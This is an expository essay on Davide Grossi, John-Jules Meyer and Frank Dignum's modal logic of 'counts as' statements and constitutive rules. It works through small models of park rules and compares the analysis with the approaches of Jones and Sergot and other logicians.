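# Davide Grossi's formal analysis of counts-as conditionals and constitutive rules

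## What is a counts-as rule, and why does it need a logic?

A counts-as statement has the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, raising a hand counts as making a bid at an auction, and a certain arrangement of pieces counts as checkmate in chess. The American philosopher John Searle made the formula well known in the 1960s, when he used it to explain how institutions such as money, marriage and government can exist. Between 2005 and 2008, Davide Grossi, John-Jules Meyer and Frank Dignum, who worked in both logic and computer science, defined what such statements mean and what follows from them. They used modal logic, which deals with what holds across possible situations and not only in the actual one. Their main claim is that people use "counts as" for several different relations, each governed by different logical laws.

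### Searle's two kinds of rules

Searle distinguishes regulative rules, which govern behaviour that could exist without them, from constitutive rules, which make new descriptions of behaviour possible. His short essay *Constitutive Rules*, published in *Argumenta*'s 2018 issue *The Background of Constitutive Rules*, illustrates the first kind with the American rule that people drive on the right, which people could drive cars without. By contrast, the rule that a chess king moves one square at a time belongs to a system of rules that together make up the game, although it sounds like a traffic regulation. Players who ignore enough of these rules are no longer playing chess.

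In chess, a position counts as checkmate when a player's king is under attack and no legal move ends the attack. Here X is the position, Y is checkmate, and C is the game of chess. Unlike a speed limit, the rule contains no order, and there is no obvious way to break it. A player who announces mate while the king still has an escape square is wrong but has not disobeyed anything. The reference to C also matters. Adriana Placani applies the formula to castling, the joint move of king and rook, and points out that the same hand movements count as castling only in a game of chess.

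The idea is older than Searle's formula. Searle regards John Rawls, who published an article on two concepts of rules in 1955, as a forerunner. Giuseppe Lorini and Wojciech Żełaniec, who edited the issue of Argumenta, trace the idea further back, to a 1923 lecture in Lwów by the Polish legal scholar Czesław Znamierowski. He spoke of "construction norms", without which certain actions could not exist, and also used chess as an example.

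The line between constitutive and regulative rules is also less clear than it looks in chess. Searle grants that constitutive rules regulate the behaviour they make possible, and that a constitutive system can have regulative parts. For example, the United States Constitution sets up a government, and its First Amendment restricts what that government may do. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz challenged the distinction itself. Corrado Roversi defends constitutive rules against challenges that include a proposal to replace them with regulative rules and some terminology. The formal work doesn't depend on settling most of this dispute, because statutes and rulebooks are full of counts-as statements and it is useful to know what follows from them whichever side is right.

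Searle needs constitutive rules to explain a second distinction, between brute facts, which hold without any institution, and institutional facts, which hold only because an institution's rules make them so. The term "brute fact" goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Searle's own example of a brute fact is that the Earth is 93 million miles from the Sun, and his example of an institutional fact is that he is a professor at Berkeley. Institutional facts depend on people accepting the rules, but they are not matters of opinion, since someone who thinks that a twenty-dollar bill is worth five dollars is mistaken.

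Institutional facts can also build on one another, so that the Y of one counts-as rule becomes the X of the next. In Searle's example, uttering a certain sentence counts as making a promise, making certain sorts of promises counts as undertaking a legal obligation, and undertaking certain sorts of obligations counts as getting married.

Such rules leave some things unexplained. Lorini and Żełaniec retell a thought experiment by Hubert Schwyzer, who in 1969 imagined a people whose priest goes through a game of chess once a year to learn the will of the gods. They believe that if white mates black, the crops will flourish. The priest follows every rule of chess, and the final position counts as checkmate, yet nobody wins or loses. The definition of checkmate therefore doesn't explain what makes chess a game. A logic of counts-as statements is limited in the same way, since it can show what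 follows from the rules but not why anyone has them.

### Vehicles in the park

An example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart shows what counts-as statements do in law. Suppose a rule forbids taking vehicles into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but the rule does not settle whether a bicycle, a pair of roller skates or a toy car is one. Somebody has to decide, and the decision takes the form of a counts-as statement, such as "a bicycle counts as a vehicle under these park rules". The ban then applies to bicycles, even though its wording has not changed.

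The ban is a regulative rule that attaches a consequence to a general term, while the counts-as statement fixes what falls under that term. Grossi's doctoral thesis, *Designing invisible handcuffs* (2007), generalises this point to institutions. An institution imposes its own terms on a domain, and those terms provide the norms for conduct, so one can think of an institution as a terminology that holds in a context. Hart was interested in how a judge should decide unclear cases. The logic applies only after somebody has decided, so it does not help settle whether a bicycle ought to count as a vehicle.

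Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2005), in *Modal logic investigations in the semantics of counts-as*, use two towns to show why counts-as rules need a logic. Both ban vehicles from their parks, but bicycles count as vehicles in the first town and not in the second. If we leave out the context and write "bicycles are vehicles" and "bicycles are not vehicles", the two sentences contradict each other as soon as there is one bicycle, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Yet two neighbouring towns can have different park rules without contradiction. The words "in context C" must therefore affect what a counts-as rule implies, and a logic has to specify how.

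### Contexts as sets of situations

The analysis starts with possible situations, which are ways things could be in which every sentence under discussion is either true or false. Let *b* stand for "the thing at the park gate is a bicycle" and *v* for "the thing at the park gate is a vehicle". There are four possible situations, one for each combination of true and false.

| Situation | Bicycle (*b*) | Vehicle (*v*) | *b* → *v* | In the first town's context | In the second town's context |
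|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | true | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | false | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | true | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | true | yes | yes |

The arrow in *b* → *v* is material implication, the simplest "if … then" in logic. It is false when the first part is true and the second false, and true in every other case. This makes it a very weak connective. In situation 3 the thing at the gate might be a lorry. Then "if it is a bicycle, it is a vehicle" is true just because the thing is not a bicycle, regardless of how the town classifies bicycles. To express a classification, the implication has to hold across a range of situations.

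That range is the context of a normative system, which is a set of rules such as a statute or the rules of a game. The context is the set of possible situations that satisfy all of those rules. The first town's rule, *b* → *v*, excludes situation 2 and leaves 1, 3 and 4. If the second town has the opposite rule, that a bicycle is not a vehicle (*b* → ¬*v*, where ¬ means "not"), its context excludes situation 1 and leaves 2, 3 and 4.

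A context in this sense is a set of situations that satisfy the rules, not a place, and it can include situations in which people misbehave. If the ban takes the form "a vehicle in the park is a violation", then a situation with a lorry in the park and a violation satisfies the rule. The context excludes situations with a lorry in the park and no violation.

For a context *c* and a sentence φ, the formula [*c*]φ means that φ holds in every situation of context *c*. If 1 and 2 are the contexts of the two towns, then [1](*b* → *v*) is true, because the implication holds in situations 1, 3 and 4. The formula [2](*b* → *v*) is false, because the second town's context includes situation 2, which contains a bicycle that is not a vehicle. The two towns' classifications can therefore both be expressed without contradiction.

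The notation also distinguishes a rulebook that is silent on bicycles from one that exempts them. In ordinary speech, we can correctly say of both that bicycles do not count as vehicles there. But if the second council had passed no rule about bicycles, its context would contain all four situations, and neither [2](*b* → *v*) nor [2](*b* → ¬*v*) would be true.

We can now check Searle's chain from utterance to marriage. Suppose [*c*](X → Y) and [*c*](Y → Z) are both true, and take any situation in *c* where X holds. Y holds there by the first formula, so Z holds there by the second. Hence [*c*](X → Z). The proof works only if both steps use the same context. If bicycles are vehicles in one town, and only another town bans vehicles, it doesn't follow that either town bans bicycles. The middle term, Y, must also be the same in both steps. In Searle's example it does not match exactly, because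 the first step yields a promise, while the second starts from "certain sorts" of promises. Getting from the utterance to the obligation requires the further premise that this promise was of the right sort.

### One town cannot rewrite another's rules

In many modal logics, a formula like [*c*]φ may be true in one situation and false in another, because each situation has its own set of alternatives in which φ must hold. In Grossi's logic, a context contains the same situations wherever the formula is evaluated. The first town's context contains situations 1, 3 and 4, so [1](*b* → *v*) is true everywhere if *b* → *v* holds in those three situations, and false everywhere otherwise.

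In situation 2, the bicycle is not a vehicle, so *b* → *v* is false. But [1](*b* → *v*) is true there, as it is in the other three situations. Hence [*c*]φ does not imply φ, because a classification can hold throughout a context and fail in a situation outside it.

The same holds when one context operator stands inside another. If [1]φ is true, then [2][1]φ is also true, because [1]φ is true everywhere, including throughout the second town's context. If [1]φ is false, it is false throughout that context too. For institutions, this means that the second council cannot change the first town's rules. It can copy the first town's definition of a vehicle, but that changes only its own context. Suppose it adopted as one of its own rules ¬[1](*b* → *v*), the denial that bicycles count as vehicles in the first town. That sentence is false in all four situations, so no situation would satisfy the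 second town's rules, and its context would be empty. Every sentence holds trivially in every situation of an empty context, so in the second town bicycles and prams would count as both vehicles and non-vehicles. The first town's rules would stay the same.

Because the first town's rules are the same from every situation in the model, the model contains no situation in which the first council voted the other way. The notation therefore cannot express a sentence such as "had the vote gone differently, bicycles would be welcome", and representing an amendment requires a new model with a new context. This limitation seems acceptable because the analysis sets out to describe a fixed rulebook.

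### The authors and the papers

Grossi wrote the thesis at Utrecht University, where Meyer and Dignum were computer scientists with a long-standing interest in norms for software agents. According to the *Davide Grossi* page on dblp, a computer science publication index, Grossi later moved to the University of Groningen. All three worked on multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs interact to carry out complex tasks. The designer of such a system wants the programs to stay autonomous and the system as a whole to behave well. Human societies use institutions for the same purpose, and Grossi reasoned that anyone who wants to build institutions for software first needs a formal theory of what an institution is. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot had already applied logic to Searle's formula, publishing a logic of counts-as in 1996.

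Grossi and his two colleagues presented the paper with the two towns first, in June 2005, at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL) in Italy. It treats counts-as statements as classifications that hold relative to a context. In July 2006, at the DEON workshop in Utrecht on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, they questioned whether classification fully accounts for counts-as. The "DEON paper", named after the workshop, is *Counts-as: Classification or Constitution?* (Grossi, Meyer and Dignum, 2006). It is easy to confuse with a separate, longer article from the same year, *Classificatory Aspects of Counts-as* (Grossi, Meyer and Dignum, 2006), in the *Journal of Logic and Computation*, pages 613 to 643.

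Grossi's thesis followed in September 2007. In the same year, Grossi, Meyer and Dignum released a seminar paper, *On the Logic of Constitutive Rules* (2007). It was an early version of their fullest treatment, *The many faces of counts-as* (2008), which came out in the *Journal of Applied Logic* in June 2008 with almost word for word the same abstract. In it they distinguish three readings of "X counts as Y in context C", the weakest of which is the formula [*c*](X → Y).

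## What are the three meanings of "counts as"?

Grossi, Meyer and Dignum begin with a short argument. It is a rule under some normative system that self-propelled conveyances count as vehicles. Cars always count as self-propelled conveyances. Therefore cars count as vehicles under that system.

The argument looks sound, and all three sentences use "count as", but they are different kinds of statement. The first reports a rule that somebody adopted. The second describes cars and would stay true if the council repealed all its rules. The third depends on the rule in the first but did not have to be enacted separately.

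Grossi and colleagues' DEON paper had separated only two of the three readings, one classificatory and one constitutive. In his lecture slides *Some Themes in the Logic of Norms*, Grossi defends separating the readings by citing the logician Alfred Tarski's 1944 advice to accept that one word can stand for several concepts, define each concept, and give each its own name. The alternative is to choose axioms for "counts as" directly and then argue about whether to include, say, transitivity. Grossi thinks this goes wrong when the expression is ambiguous, and transitivity is a good example of the problem.

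### A model with six situations

We can test each definition in a small model with three atomic sentences about the thing at the park gate: "it is a car", "it is self-propelled" and "it is a vehicle". Each sentence can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. Cars are always self-propelled, so we remove the two combinations in which the thing is a car but not self-propelled, leaving six.

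| Situation | Car | Self-propelled | Vehicle | Self-propelled → vehicle | In context *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | true | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | false | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | true | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no | false | no |
| 5 | no | no | yes | true | yes |
| 6 | no | no | no | true | yes |

The universal context, *u*, contains all six situations, and [*u*]φ means that φ holds in every situation. The normative system has a single rule, self-propelled → vehicle. This rule excludes situations 2 and 4, so the context *c* consists of 1, 3, 5 and 6. Situation 5, which might contain a horse-drawn cart, satisfies the rule because the rule does not require vehicles to be self-propelled.

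"Always" in the second premise therefore means "in every situation of the model". Whoever builds the model decides which situations to include, and the logic provides no way to check that decision. If we had kept all eight combinations, "cars are self-propelled" would no longer hold in the universal context, and the rule would not make all cars vehicles.

### Contextual classification

The weakest reading, [*c*](A → B), requires every A-situation in the context to be a B-situation. All three sentences of the argument are true in this sense, since each implication holds in situations 1, 3, 5 and 6.

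Contextual classification inherits its laws from material implication. It is reflexive, because A → A is true in every situation. It is transitive, as the proof for Searle's chain showed. It also allows strengthening of the antecedent, so if A counts as B, then "A and D" counts as B, because every situation in *c* with both A and D is one with A, and B holds in all of those. For example, if self-propelled things count as vehicles, then so do red self-propelled things.

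Two further laws concern "and" and "or". If A counts as B and also as C, then A counts as B-and-C. If A counts as C and B counts as C, then A-or-B counts as C. The legal philosopher Alf Ross's story of an imaginary tribe shows why lawyers need such laws. In the tribe, anyone who eats the chief's food, kills a totem animal or meets his mother-in-law becomes "tû-tû", and anyone who is tû-tû must undergo purification. Ross thought the word refers to nothing but reduces the number of rules needed. Connecting three infringements to four consequences one by one takes twelve rules. With tû-tû as a middle term it takes seven, three leading to the term and four leading from it. Ross believed that much legal vocabulary works like this, and transitivity lets us infer the consequence from the infringement.

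Contextual classification makes too many counts-as statements true. Cars count as cars in every context. Self-propelled things that are not vehicles count as cars in *c*, or as anything else, because no situation in *c* contains such things. "Cars count as self-propelled" is also true in *c*, even though the normative system contributes nothing to it.

### Proper contextual classification

The next definition adds a condition to exclude such cases. A properly counts as B in *c* if

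[*c*](A → B) ∧ ¬[*u*](A → B).

The implication must hold throughout the context and fail in at least one situation of the model. Grossi connects this with Searle's point that constitutive rules make new descriptions possible. If the implication holds in every situation, the rule has added no new descriptions.

In the model, "cars are self-propelled" fails this test because it holds in all six situations. "Cars are vehicles" passes because situation 2 contains a car that is not a vehicle. "Self-propelled things are vehicles" passes because situations 2 and 4 contain self-propelled things that are not vehicles.

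With the extra condition, reflexivity fails in every case, because A → A holds in the universal context, so nothing properly counts as itself. Strengthening of the antecedent also fails. Self-propelled things properly count as vehicles, but self-propelled things that are vehicles do not, since "if it is self-propelled and a vehicle, it is a vehicle" is a truth of logic.

To see that transitivity fails, suppose the council adds the converse rule that vehicles are self-propelled. The context shrinks to situations 1, 3 and 6. Cars still properly count as vehicles, because of situation 2. Vehicles now properly count as self-propelled, because situation 5, outside the new context, contains a vehicle that is not. Chaining the two gives "cars count as self-propelled", which holds everywhere and so is not a proper classification.

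A weaker form of chaining, which logicians call cut, is still valid. It lets us infer "A counts as C" from "A counts as B" and "A and B counts as C". The conclusion holds throughout *c* for the same reason as before. It is also proper because the second premise is a proper classification, so some situation has A and B but not C, and A → C fails there. In the failed chain, the only situation in which a vehicle was not self-propelled contained no car, so it was not a counterexample to "cars are self-propelled".

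When these inferences fail, their conclusions still hold as contextual classifications. If A properly counts as B, then A-and-D still counts as B in the contextual sense, whatever D is. The classification stops being proper only when A-and-D implies B in every situation of the model. For example, red self-propelled things properly count as vehicles as long as some situation contains a red self-propelled thing that is not a vehicle. Transitivity is limited in the same way. If A properly counts as B and B properly counts as C, then A always counts as C at least in the contextual sense.

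Grossi presents it as a success that proper contextual classification keeps the laws that Jones and Sergot proposed in 1996 and drops the ones they rejected, such as strengthening of the antecedent. Transitivity is an exception, because Jones and Sergot accepted it, and Grossi puts a question mark beside it on the slide. The stronger argument is that the definitions show why transitivity holds for contextual classification but fails for proper contextual classification. People who disagreed about the law may have had different relations in mind.

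### Constitutive counts-as

Neither definition so far separates the rule about self-propelled things from its consequence for cars. Both are proper classifications, yet only one is a rule of the system. To mark the difference, the strongest reading refers to the list of rules itself. Let Γ be that list, and let Γ inside a formula stand for all the rules joined by "and". Then "A counts as B" is constitutive in *c* if A → B is one of the rules in Γ and

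[*c*]Γ ∧ [−*c*]¬Γ ∧ ¬[*u*](A → B).

The first part, [*c*]Γ, means that every rule holds in every situation of the context. By itself, this allows a context that is too small. For example, the rule holds in situations 1 and 3, but if the context contained only those two, everything in it would count as a vehicle, even though no rule requires this.

The second part prevents this. The operator [−*c*] ranges over the situations outside *c*, so [−*c*]¬Γ means that each of them breaks at least one rule. In the model, the situations outside *c* are 2 and 4, and both break the rule. If the context contained only 1 and 3, situations 5 and 6 would lie outside it without breaking any rule, and the condition would fail. Together, the two parts mean that the context contains exactly the situations that satisfy the rules. Grossi cites a precedent, Hector Levesque's 1990 logic of "all I know", which similarly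 expresses that an agent knows certain things and nothing else.

The last part, ¬[*u*](A → B), excludes rules that already hold in every situation in the model. Suppose a council writes "cars are self-propelled" into its rulebook. The sentence is now on the list, but no situation in the model breaks it, so the context is unchanged and it would be strange to say the council had constituted anything.

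Every constitutive counts-as statement is a proper contextual classification, and every proper contextual classification is by definition a contextual one. To prove the first claim, suppose A → B is constitutive in *c*. Then it belongs to Γ, and all of Γ holds throughout *c*, so [*c*](A → B) is true. The last part of the definition requires ¬[*u*](A → B), so the classification is proper. The converses fail. In the model, "cars are self-propelled" is only a contextual classification, "cars are vehicles" is a proper one but not constitutive, and "self-propelled things are vehicles" is constitutive.

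It also follows that nothing is constituted in the universal context, so an institution has to exclude some possibility to constitute anything. If *c* were *u*, the first part of the definition would make every rule true in all situations, but the last part would require A → B to be false in one of them.

The argument about cars is valid when we read its first premise as constitutive and its second as a classification in the universal context. Any car in a situation in *c* is self-propelled, since cars are self-propelled everywhere. The rule holds in *c*, so the car is a vehicle. Therefore [*c*](car → vehicle) holds.

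Strictly, the two premises support only a contextual classification. To conclude that cars *properly* count as vehicles, we also need the premise that in some situation a car is not a vehicle, as in situation 2. If we delete situation 2, the rule is still constitutive because of situation 4, and both premises remain true, but cars are vehicles in every remaining situation, so the classification is no longer proper.

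The argument is also valid if we read all three sentences as contextual classifications, so validity gives no reason to prefer the finer reading. The finer reading is useful because it lets us tell which sentences would stay true if the rules changed. Suppose the council repeals its rule and has no others. The context then grows to all six situations, and cars no longer count as vehicles, but they still count as self-propelled. Someone who had recorded all three sentences as [*c*](A → B) could not have predicted this from the record.

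None of the three definitions requires the term B to be new, although Ross's tribe and Searle's institutions both seem to introduce new terms. Grossi handles new terms separately, with an operator that keeps the truth values of some atoms fixed and lets the others vary. In situation 1 the thing at the gate is a self-propelled vehicle. If we keep "car" and "self-propelled" fixed and let "vehicle" vary, we reach situation 2, where the rule is false. The rule's truth in situation 1 therefore depends on how the council's own term applies. In this further sense of "counts as", the institution adds both a word to the language and a classification.

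### Axioms and completeness

Each reading needs a somewhat richer logic than the one before. In the axioms below, X and Y stand for any contexts.

| Axiom or rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [X](φ → ψ) → ([X]φ → [X]ψ) | Modus ponens works inside a context |
| If φ is a theorem, so is [X]φ | Logical truths hold in every context |
| [X]φ → [Y][X]φ | What holds in X is a fact about X from the standpoint of any Y |
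| ¬[X]φ → [Y]¬[X]φ | The same goes for what does not hold in X |
| [*u*]φ → φ | What holds everywhere holds here |
| [*c*]φ ∧ [−*c*]φ → [*u*]φ | A context and its complement cover all situations |

The first four, with ordinary propositional logic, are enough for contextual classification. Proper contextual classification also needs the axiom [*u*]φ → φ. Together they imply that whatever holds everywhere holds in each context. If [*u*]φ is true, then [*c*][*u*]φ is true by the third line of the table. Since [*u*]φ → φ is a theorem, it holds inside *c*, and modus ponens inside *c* gives [*c*]φ.

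Constitutive counts-as needs the last line of the table and a way to express that no situation lies both inside and outside a context. Grossi does this with names, which are atoms true in exactly one situation each. A further axiom prevents any named situation from belonging to both *c* and −*c*. Without names, no formula of the language could express that there is no overlap, because we could replace each shared situation with two copies, one in *c* and one in −*c*, and every formula would keep its truth value.

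Names also make it possible to apply a classification to a single case. Suppose Γ defines *c*, and self-propelled things count as vehicles in *c*. If the rules hold in situation *i* and the thing at the gate in *i* is self-propelled, then it is a vehicle in *i*. This inference works for situations 1 and 3 but not for situation 2, where the rules do not hold even though the thing is self-propelled.

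Grossi states soundness and strong completeness as results for all three systems. Soundness means that everything provable from the axioms is true in the models. Strong completeness means that any conclusion that follows from a set of premises, even an infinite one, can be derived from those premises using the axioms.

In the logic of proper contextual classification, deciding whether some model makes a given formula true is NP-complete, as it is in propositional logic. Grossi shows this with a translation that treats "we are in context *c*" as an additional atom and rewrites [*c*]φ as [*u*](*c* → φ). If we extend this translation to −*c*, the first two parts of the constitutive definition reduce to [*u*](*c* ↔ Γ), which has the form of a dictionary definition.

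### How much depends on the wording of the rules

The two classificatory readings of "counts as" depend only on which situations belong to the context, while the constitutive reading also depends on how the rules are written.

Suppose the council replaces "if it is self-propelled, it is a vehicle" with the contrapositive, "if it is not a vehicle, it is not self-propelled". The two sentences are true in exactly the same situations, so the context and its classifications stay the same. But self-propelled → vehicle is no longer on the list. By the definition, being self-propelled no longer constitutes being a vehicle, and not being a vehicle now constitutes not being self-propelled. That sounds absurd, because a council can't stop something from being self-propelled by deciding that it isn't a vehicle.

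More ordinary redrafting has the same effect. A statute may have one clause for motorcycles and another for lorries, and a later edition may merge them into "motorcycles and lorries are vehicles". The merger changes nobody's legal position, but "motorcycles count as vehicles" was constitutive before it and is only a proper classification afterwards. In general, classifications follow from constitutive statements by logic alone, but further constitutive statements do not. A statement has to be on the list already to be constitutive.

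Grossi, Meyer and Dignum accept this dependence. On their view, constitutive rules are the rules that a normative system explicitly contains, so a different list of rules is a different system even when it defines the same context. To support this emphasis on the list, Grossi cites Mario Ricciardi, who held that a rule is constitutive only as part of a set of rules, and David Makinson, who held that there is "no logic of norms without a system of which they form part".

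The failure of the obvious repair strengthens the defence. If we call A → B constitutive whenever it appears in *any* list that defines the same context, every proper classification becomes constitutive. For example, "Cars are vehicles" already holds throughout *c*, so adding it to Γ excludes no further situations, and the longer list still defines *c*. We could then no longer distinguish what the council enacted from what merely follows.

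Banning redundant rules does not help either. Suppose a rulebook has two rules, "cars are vehicles" and "self-propelled things other than cars are vehicles". In the model, it defines the same context as the original rule. Neither rule is redundant, because dropping the first would let situation 2 into the context and dropping the second would let in situation 4. So "cars are vehicles" would be constitutive under this rulebook too.

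Distinguishing rules from their consequences therefore requires some dependence on wording, at least if the only other thing we have to go on is the set of situations the rules allow. This seems reasonable for questions about enactment and repeal, since legislatures vote on clauses and courts cite them. It is harder to accept if "constitutive" has Searle's meaning, that a rule makes an institutional fact possible. A lorry counts as a vehicle because of the council's decision, but it is hard to believe that its status depends on which of two equivalent sentences the council chose.

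## Where do other logicians disagree?

In their 1996 logic of counts-as, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot left "counts as" undefined and wrote it as a connective, A ⇒*c* B, where *c* is an institution. They asked which inferences with counts-as statements sound right, and chose axioms to allow those. Grossi, Meyer and Dignum work in the opposite direction, starting from definitions. Grossi and Jones later compared these two approaches with five others in a handbook chapter, *Constitutive Norms and Counts-as Conditionals* (2013).

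Each method has a drawback. Sven Ove Hansson, writing about deontic logic in the same handbook, points out that someone who only judges inferences one at a time can list good and bad ones, but never knows whether the list of good ones is complete. A definition settles every inference at once, but it may settle some wrongly if people mean something else by "counts as".

### Which laws are in dispute?

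In all the modal systems, logically equivalent sentences can replace each other on either side of "counts as", and the two laws for "and" and "or" hold. The table shows where the systems differ. Its last column gives the logic that Gelati, Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor proposed in 2004 for rules with exceptions.

| Inference | Contextual classification | Proper contextual classification | Jones and Sergot | Gelati and colleagues |
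|---|---|---|---|---|
| A counts as A | yes | no | no | yes |
| A counts as B, so A-and-D counts as B | yes | no | no | no |
| A counts as B and B as C, so A counts as C | yes | no | yes | no |
| A counts as B and A-and-B as C, so A counts as C (cut) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A counts as B, so A counts as B-or-D | yes | no | no | yes |

Jones and Sergot accept transitivity because they follow the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who studied how one action generates another by convention, as raising a hand generates a bid. If one action generates a second and the second generates a third, the first seems to generate the third. But no action generates itself, so "A counts as A" fails on this account.

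Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*, explain why anyone who wants exceptions has to choose between reflexivity and transitivity. Suppose A counts as A for every A, as reflexivity requires. Then A-and-D counts as A-and-D, and hence as A, if we may weaken the conclusion. If A counts as B, then by transitivity A-and-D counts as B, whatever D is, so no exception can apply. Jones and Sergot keep transitivity, while Gelati and his colleagues keep reflexivity because they think of counts-as as a kind of classification.

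Transitivity also depends on what *c* stands for. Yamada (2019), in *Count-as Conditionals in Channel Theory*, observes that Jones and Sergot can treat *c* as fixed because for them it is an institution. In Searle's chain from noises to marriage, however, the conditions change from step to step. Certain noises count as an English sentence almost anywhere, but saying that sentence counts as getting married only in front of a presiding official. A particular wedding satisfies the conditions for every step.

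Grossi's logic can handle this case. If the later contexts are subsets of the earlier ones, whatever holds throughout any of them also holds throughout the smallest. All the steps therefore hold in the smallest context, where we can chain them as contextual classifications.

### Getting married or impeaching Nixon

Suppose an official's words "I pronounce you man and wife" count as marrying a couple. Jones and Sergot thought it would be bizarre to conclude that the words also count as guaranteeing that either the couple is married or Nixon is impeached. In *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, Sileno, Boer and van Engers quote this passage as an example of the unsound effects that Jones and Sergot designed their conditional to avoid.

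Under contextual classification the inference is valid. If the couple is married in every situation in *c* where the official speaks the words, then in every such situation the couple is married or Nixon is impeached. The Nixon sentence also comes out true under proper contextual classification, although the table lists the general inference pattern as invalid there. The pattern fails only because the weakened conclusion may hold in every situation of the model, as "married or not married" does. Any sensible model contains at least one situation in which the official speaks, the couple stays unmarried and nobody impeaches Nixon, and that is enough to make the Nixon sentence true. Only the constitutive reading excludes the sentence, because no marriage statute has a clause about Nixon.

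Governatori and Rotolo raise the same objection with a different example. If making a bid is an institutional act, then on Grossi's analysis "making a bid or drinking some water" also holds within the institution. Their own logic does not have this consequence, but this is partly because the conclusion of a rule can only be an atomic sentence or the negation of one, so it never contains "or".

They add, fairly, that Jones and Sergot have the problem too. Besides the connective ⇒*c*, Jones and Sergot use an operator D*c*, where D*c*φ means that φ is a constraint of the institution. One of their axioms is

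(A ⇒*c* B) → D*c*(A → B).

Every counts-as statement thus yields a constraint, and constraints obey ordinary modal logic, so D*c*(words → married or Nixon impeached) follows. Contextual classification resembles D*c* more than ⇒*c*. Jones and Sergot remarked that under an institution's constraints some states of affairs "count as, or are to be classified as" others, and Grossi and Jones trace the classificatory reading to that remark. If we compare [*c*](A → B) with D*c*(A → B), the two sides agree about the Nixon example but disagree about whether such a constraint should be called "counts as".

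### Does forcing a priest to marry a couple count as marrying them?

Jones and Sergot had a more serious reason for rejecting strengthening of the antecedent. They imagine a person who has the power to marry a couple by performing a ritual, and somebody else who gets that person to perform it. For example, the bride's uncle might force a priest to perform the ritual. The couple would then be married, but we would not say that the uncle had the power to marry them. As Jones and Sergot put it, "Institutional power is not transferable in that way."

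Strengthening causes the transfer problem. If the uncle forces the priest to perform the ritual, then the priest performs it, so "the uncle forces the priest to perform the ritual" is equivalent to "the priest performs the ritual and the uncle forces him to". This has the form A-and-D, where A is "the priest performs the ritual". If A counts as marrying the couple, and strengthening is valid, then what the uncle does counts as marrying them too.

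The transfer is valid under contextual classification, and the result is harmless, because it means only that in every situation in *c* where the uncle forces the priest, the couple is married. Jones and Sergot say the same about the case, and their constraint operator yields the same conclusion. However, the statement about the uncle is not constitutive, since it is not on the list of rules. So Grossi and his co-authors can say that the uncle's act has a classification that no rule gives it.

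Does this solve the problem? I think a small change to the case shows that it does not.

Suppose the rule reads "if a priest performs the ritual, the couple is married", and Father Murphy is a priest. The rule implies that his performing the ritual counts as marrying the couple, just as it implies the statement about the uncle. Both statements are proper classifications, and neither is on the list. Yet of the two men, only Father Murphy has the power to marry people.

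The drafters could instead write one rule for each priest. The list would then include a rule for Father Murphy and nothing about the uncle. But the constitutive reading then moves the problem to the drafting of the rules, and who can marry people should not depend on how the rules are drafted. Jones and Sergot also need a rule for each priest, because their logic lacks strengthening of the antecedent and so does not take us from "a priest" to "Father Murphy".

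A better solution must specify who acts and in what role. In *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, Herzig, Lorini and Troquard distinguish one physical action causing another from an action counting as an institutional one when someone in a given role performs it. In these terms, the uncle causes the priest's action, and the priest's action counts as marrying the couple. Grossi's three definitions include neither agents nor causes, so they cannot express this distinction.

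### From actual facts to institutional facts

Jones and Sergot also wanted to get from what actually happens to what holds in the institution. For this they adopted a further axiom:

(A ⇒*c* B) → (A → D*c*A).

By the new axiom, if A has consequences under the institution's rules and A is the case, then A also holds within the institution. In a wedding, for example, *p* could mean that the official pronounces the words and *m* that the couple is married. From *p* ⇒*c* *m* and *p*, the new axiom gives D*c**p*. The earlier axiom gives D*c*(*p* → *m*). Together they give D*c**m*, so the couple is married within the institution.

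Grossi, Meyer and Dignum reject the new axiom because it can give false results, as it does for a racing driver without a licence. Suppose that drivers count as road users under a traffic code that reserves the word "driver" for people with licences. The racing driver is a driver in the ordinary sense, so by the axiom this person must also be a driver under the code, which is false. Jones and Sergot could reply that the example uses "driver" in two senses, and that a careful formalisation would use a separate term for each. That is reasonable, but it means the axiom is safe only after somebody has separated the ordinary terms from the legal ones.

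In Grossi's logic the corresponding formula, A → [*c*]A, fails for a simpler reason. In the six-situation model of the park, the thing at the gate in situation 1 is a car, but [*c*]car is false because *c* also contains situations without a car. The rule that lets us put [*c*] in front of a sentence applies only to theorems, and "it is a car" is not a theorem. This failure alone is no evidence against Jones and Sergot, because D*c*A, unlike [*c*]A, can vary from one situation to the next.

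Grossi and Jones use the wedding example to show what replaces the axiom. From the rule *p* → *m* and the fact *p*, Grossi's logic yields *m* itself, without any operator, provided that the actual situation belongs to *c*. The same condition applies in the park gate example.

This proviso requires *p* → *m* itself to hold in the actual situation. Once the official has spoken the words, we can verify this only if we already know that the couple is married. In practice, users of the logic therefore have to assume that they are describing a situation in the institution's own terms. Grossi thus puts into the premises the information that Jones and Sergot's operator expresses by marking the conclusion as institutional.

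Gelati and his colleagues reach the conclusion differently. On their definition, A counts as B when B normally holds in the institution if A is the case, and also normally holds there if A holds in the institution. The first half covers brute facts, such as the destruction of a receipt, which frees a debtor. The second covers institutional acts, such as a contract that one person makes in another's name. The racing driver example is not a problem for this definition, because the first half goes directly from A to B holding in the institution.

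### Rules with exceptions

The word "normally" in that definition allows for exceptions. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of an auction, where raising a hand may count as making a bid, but not if the person raises a hand and scratches his own head. They complain that Grossi and his co-authors disregard such exceptions.

Grossi and Jones adapt the wedding example to illustrate the alternative. One rule says that if the official pronounces the words, the couple is married. Another says that if the official pronounces the words under a death threat from the couple, they are not married, and this second rule has priority. We therefore conclude that the couple is married if we are given only the words, and that they are not married if we are also given the threat. In general, a conclusion stands if some applicable rule supports it and every opposing rule either has an unmet premise or is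 overridden by an applicable rule with higher priority.

If we put both wedding rules into Γ, Grossi's list of rules, a couple who say the words under threat would have to be both married and not married. No situation can satisfy this, so the context contains no weddings under threat, with the odd result that such weddings count as anything whatsoever.

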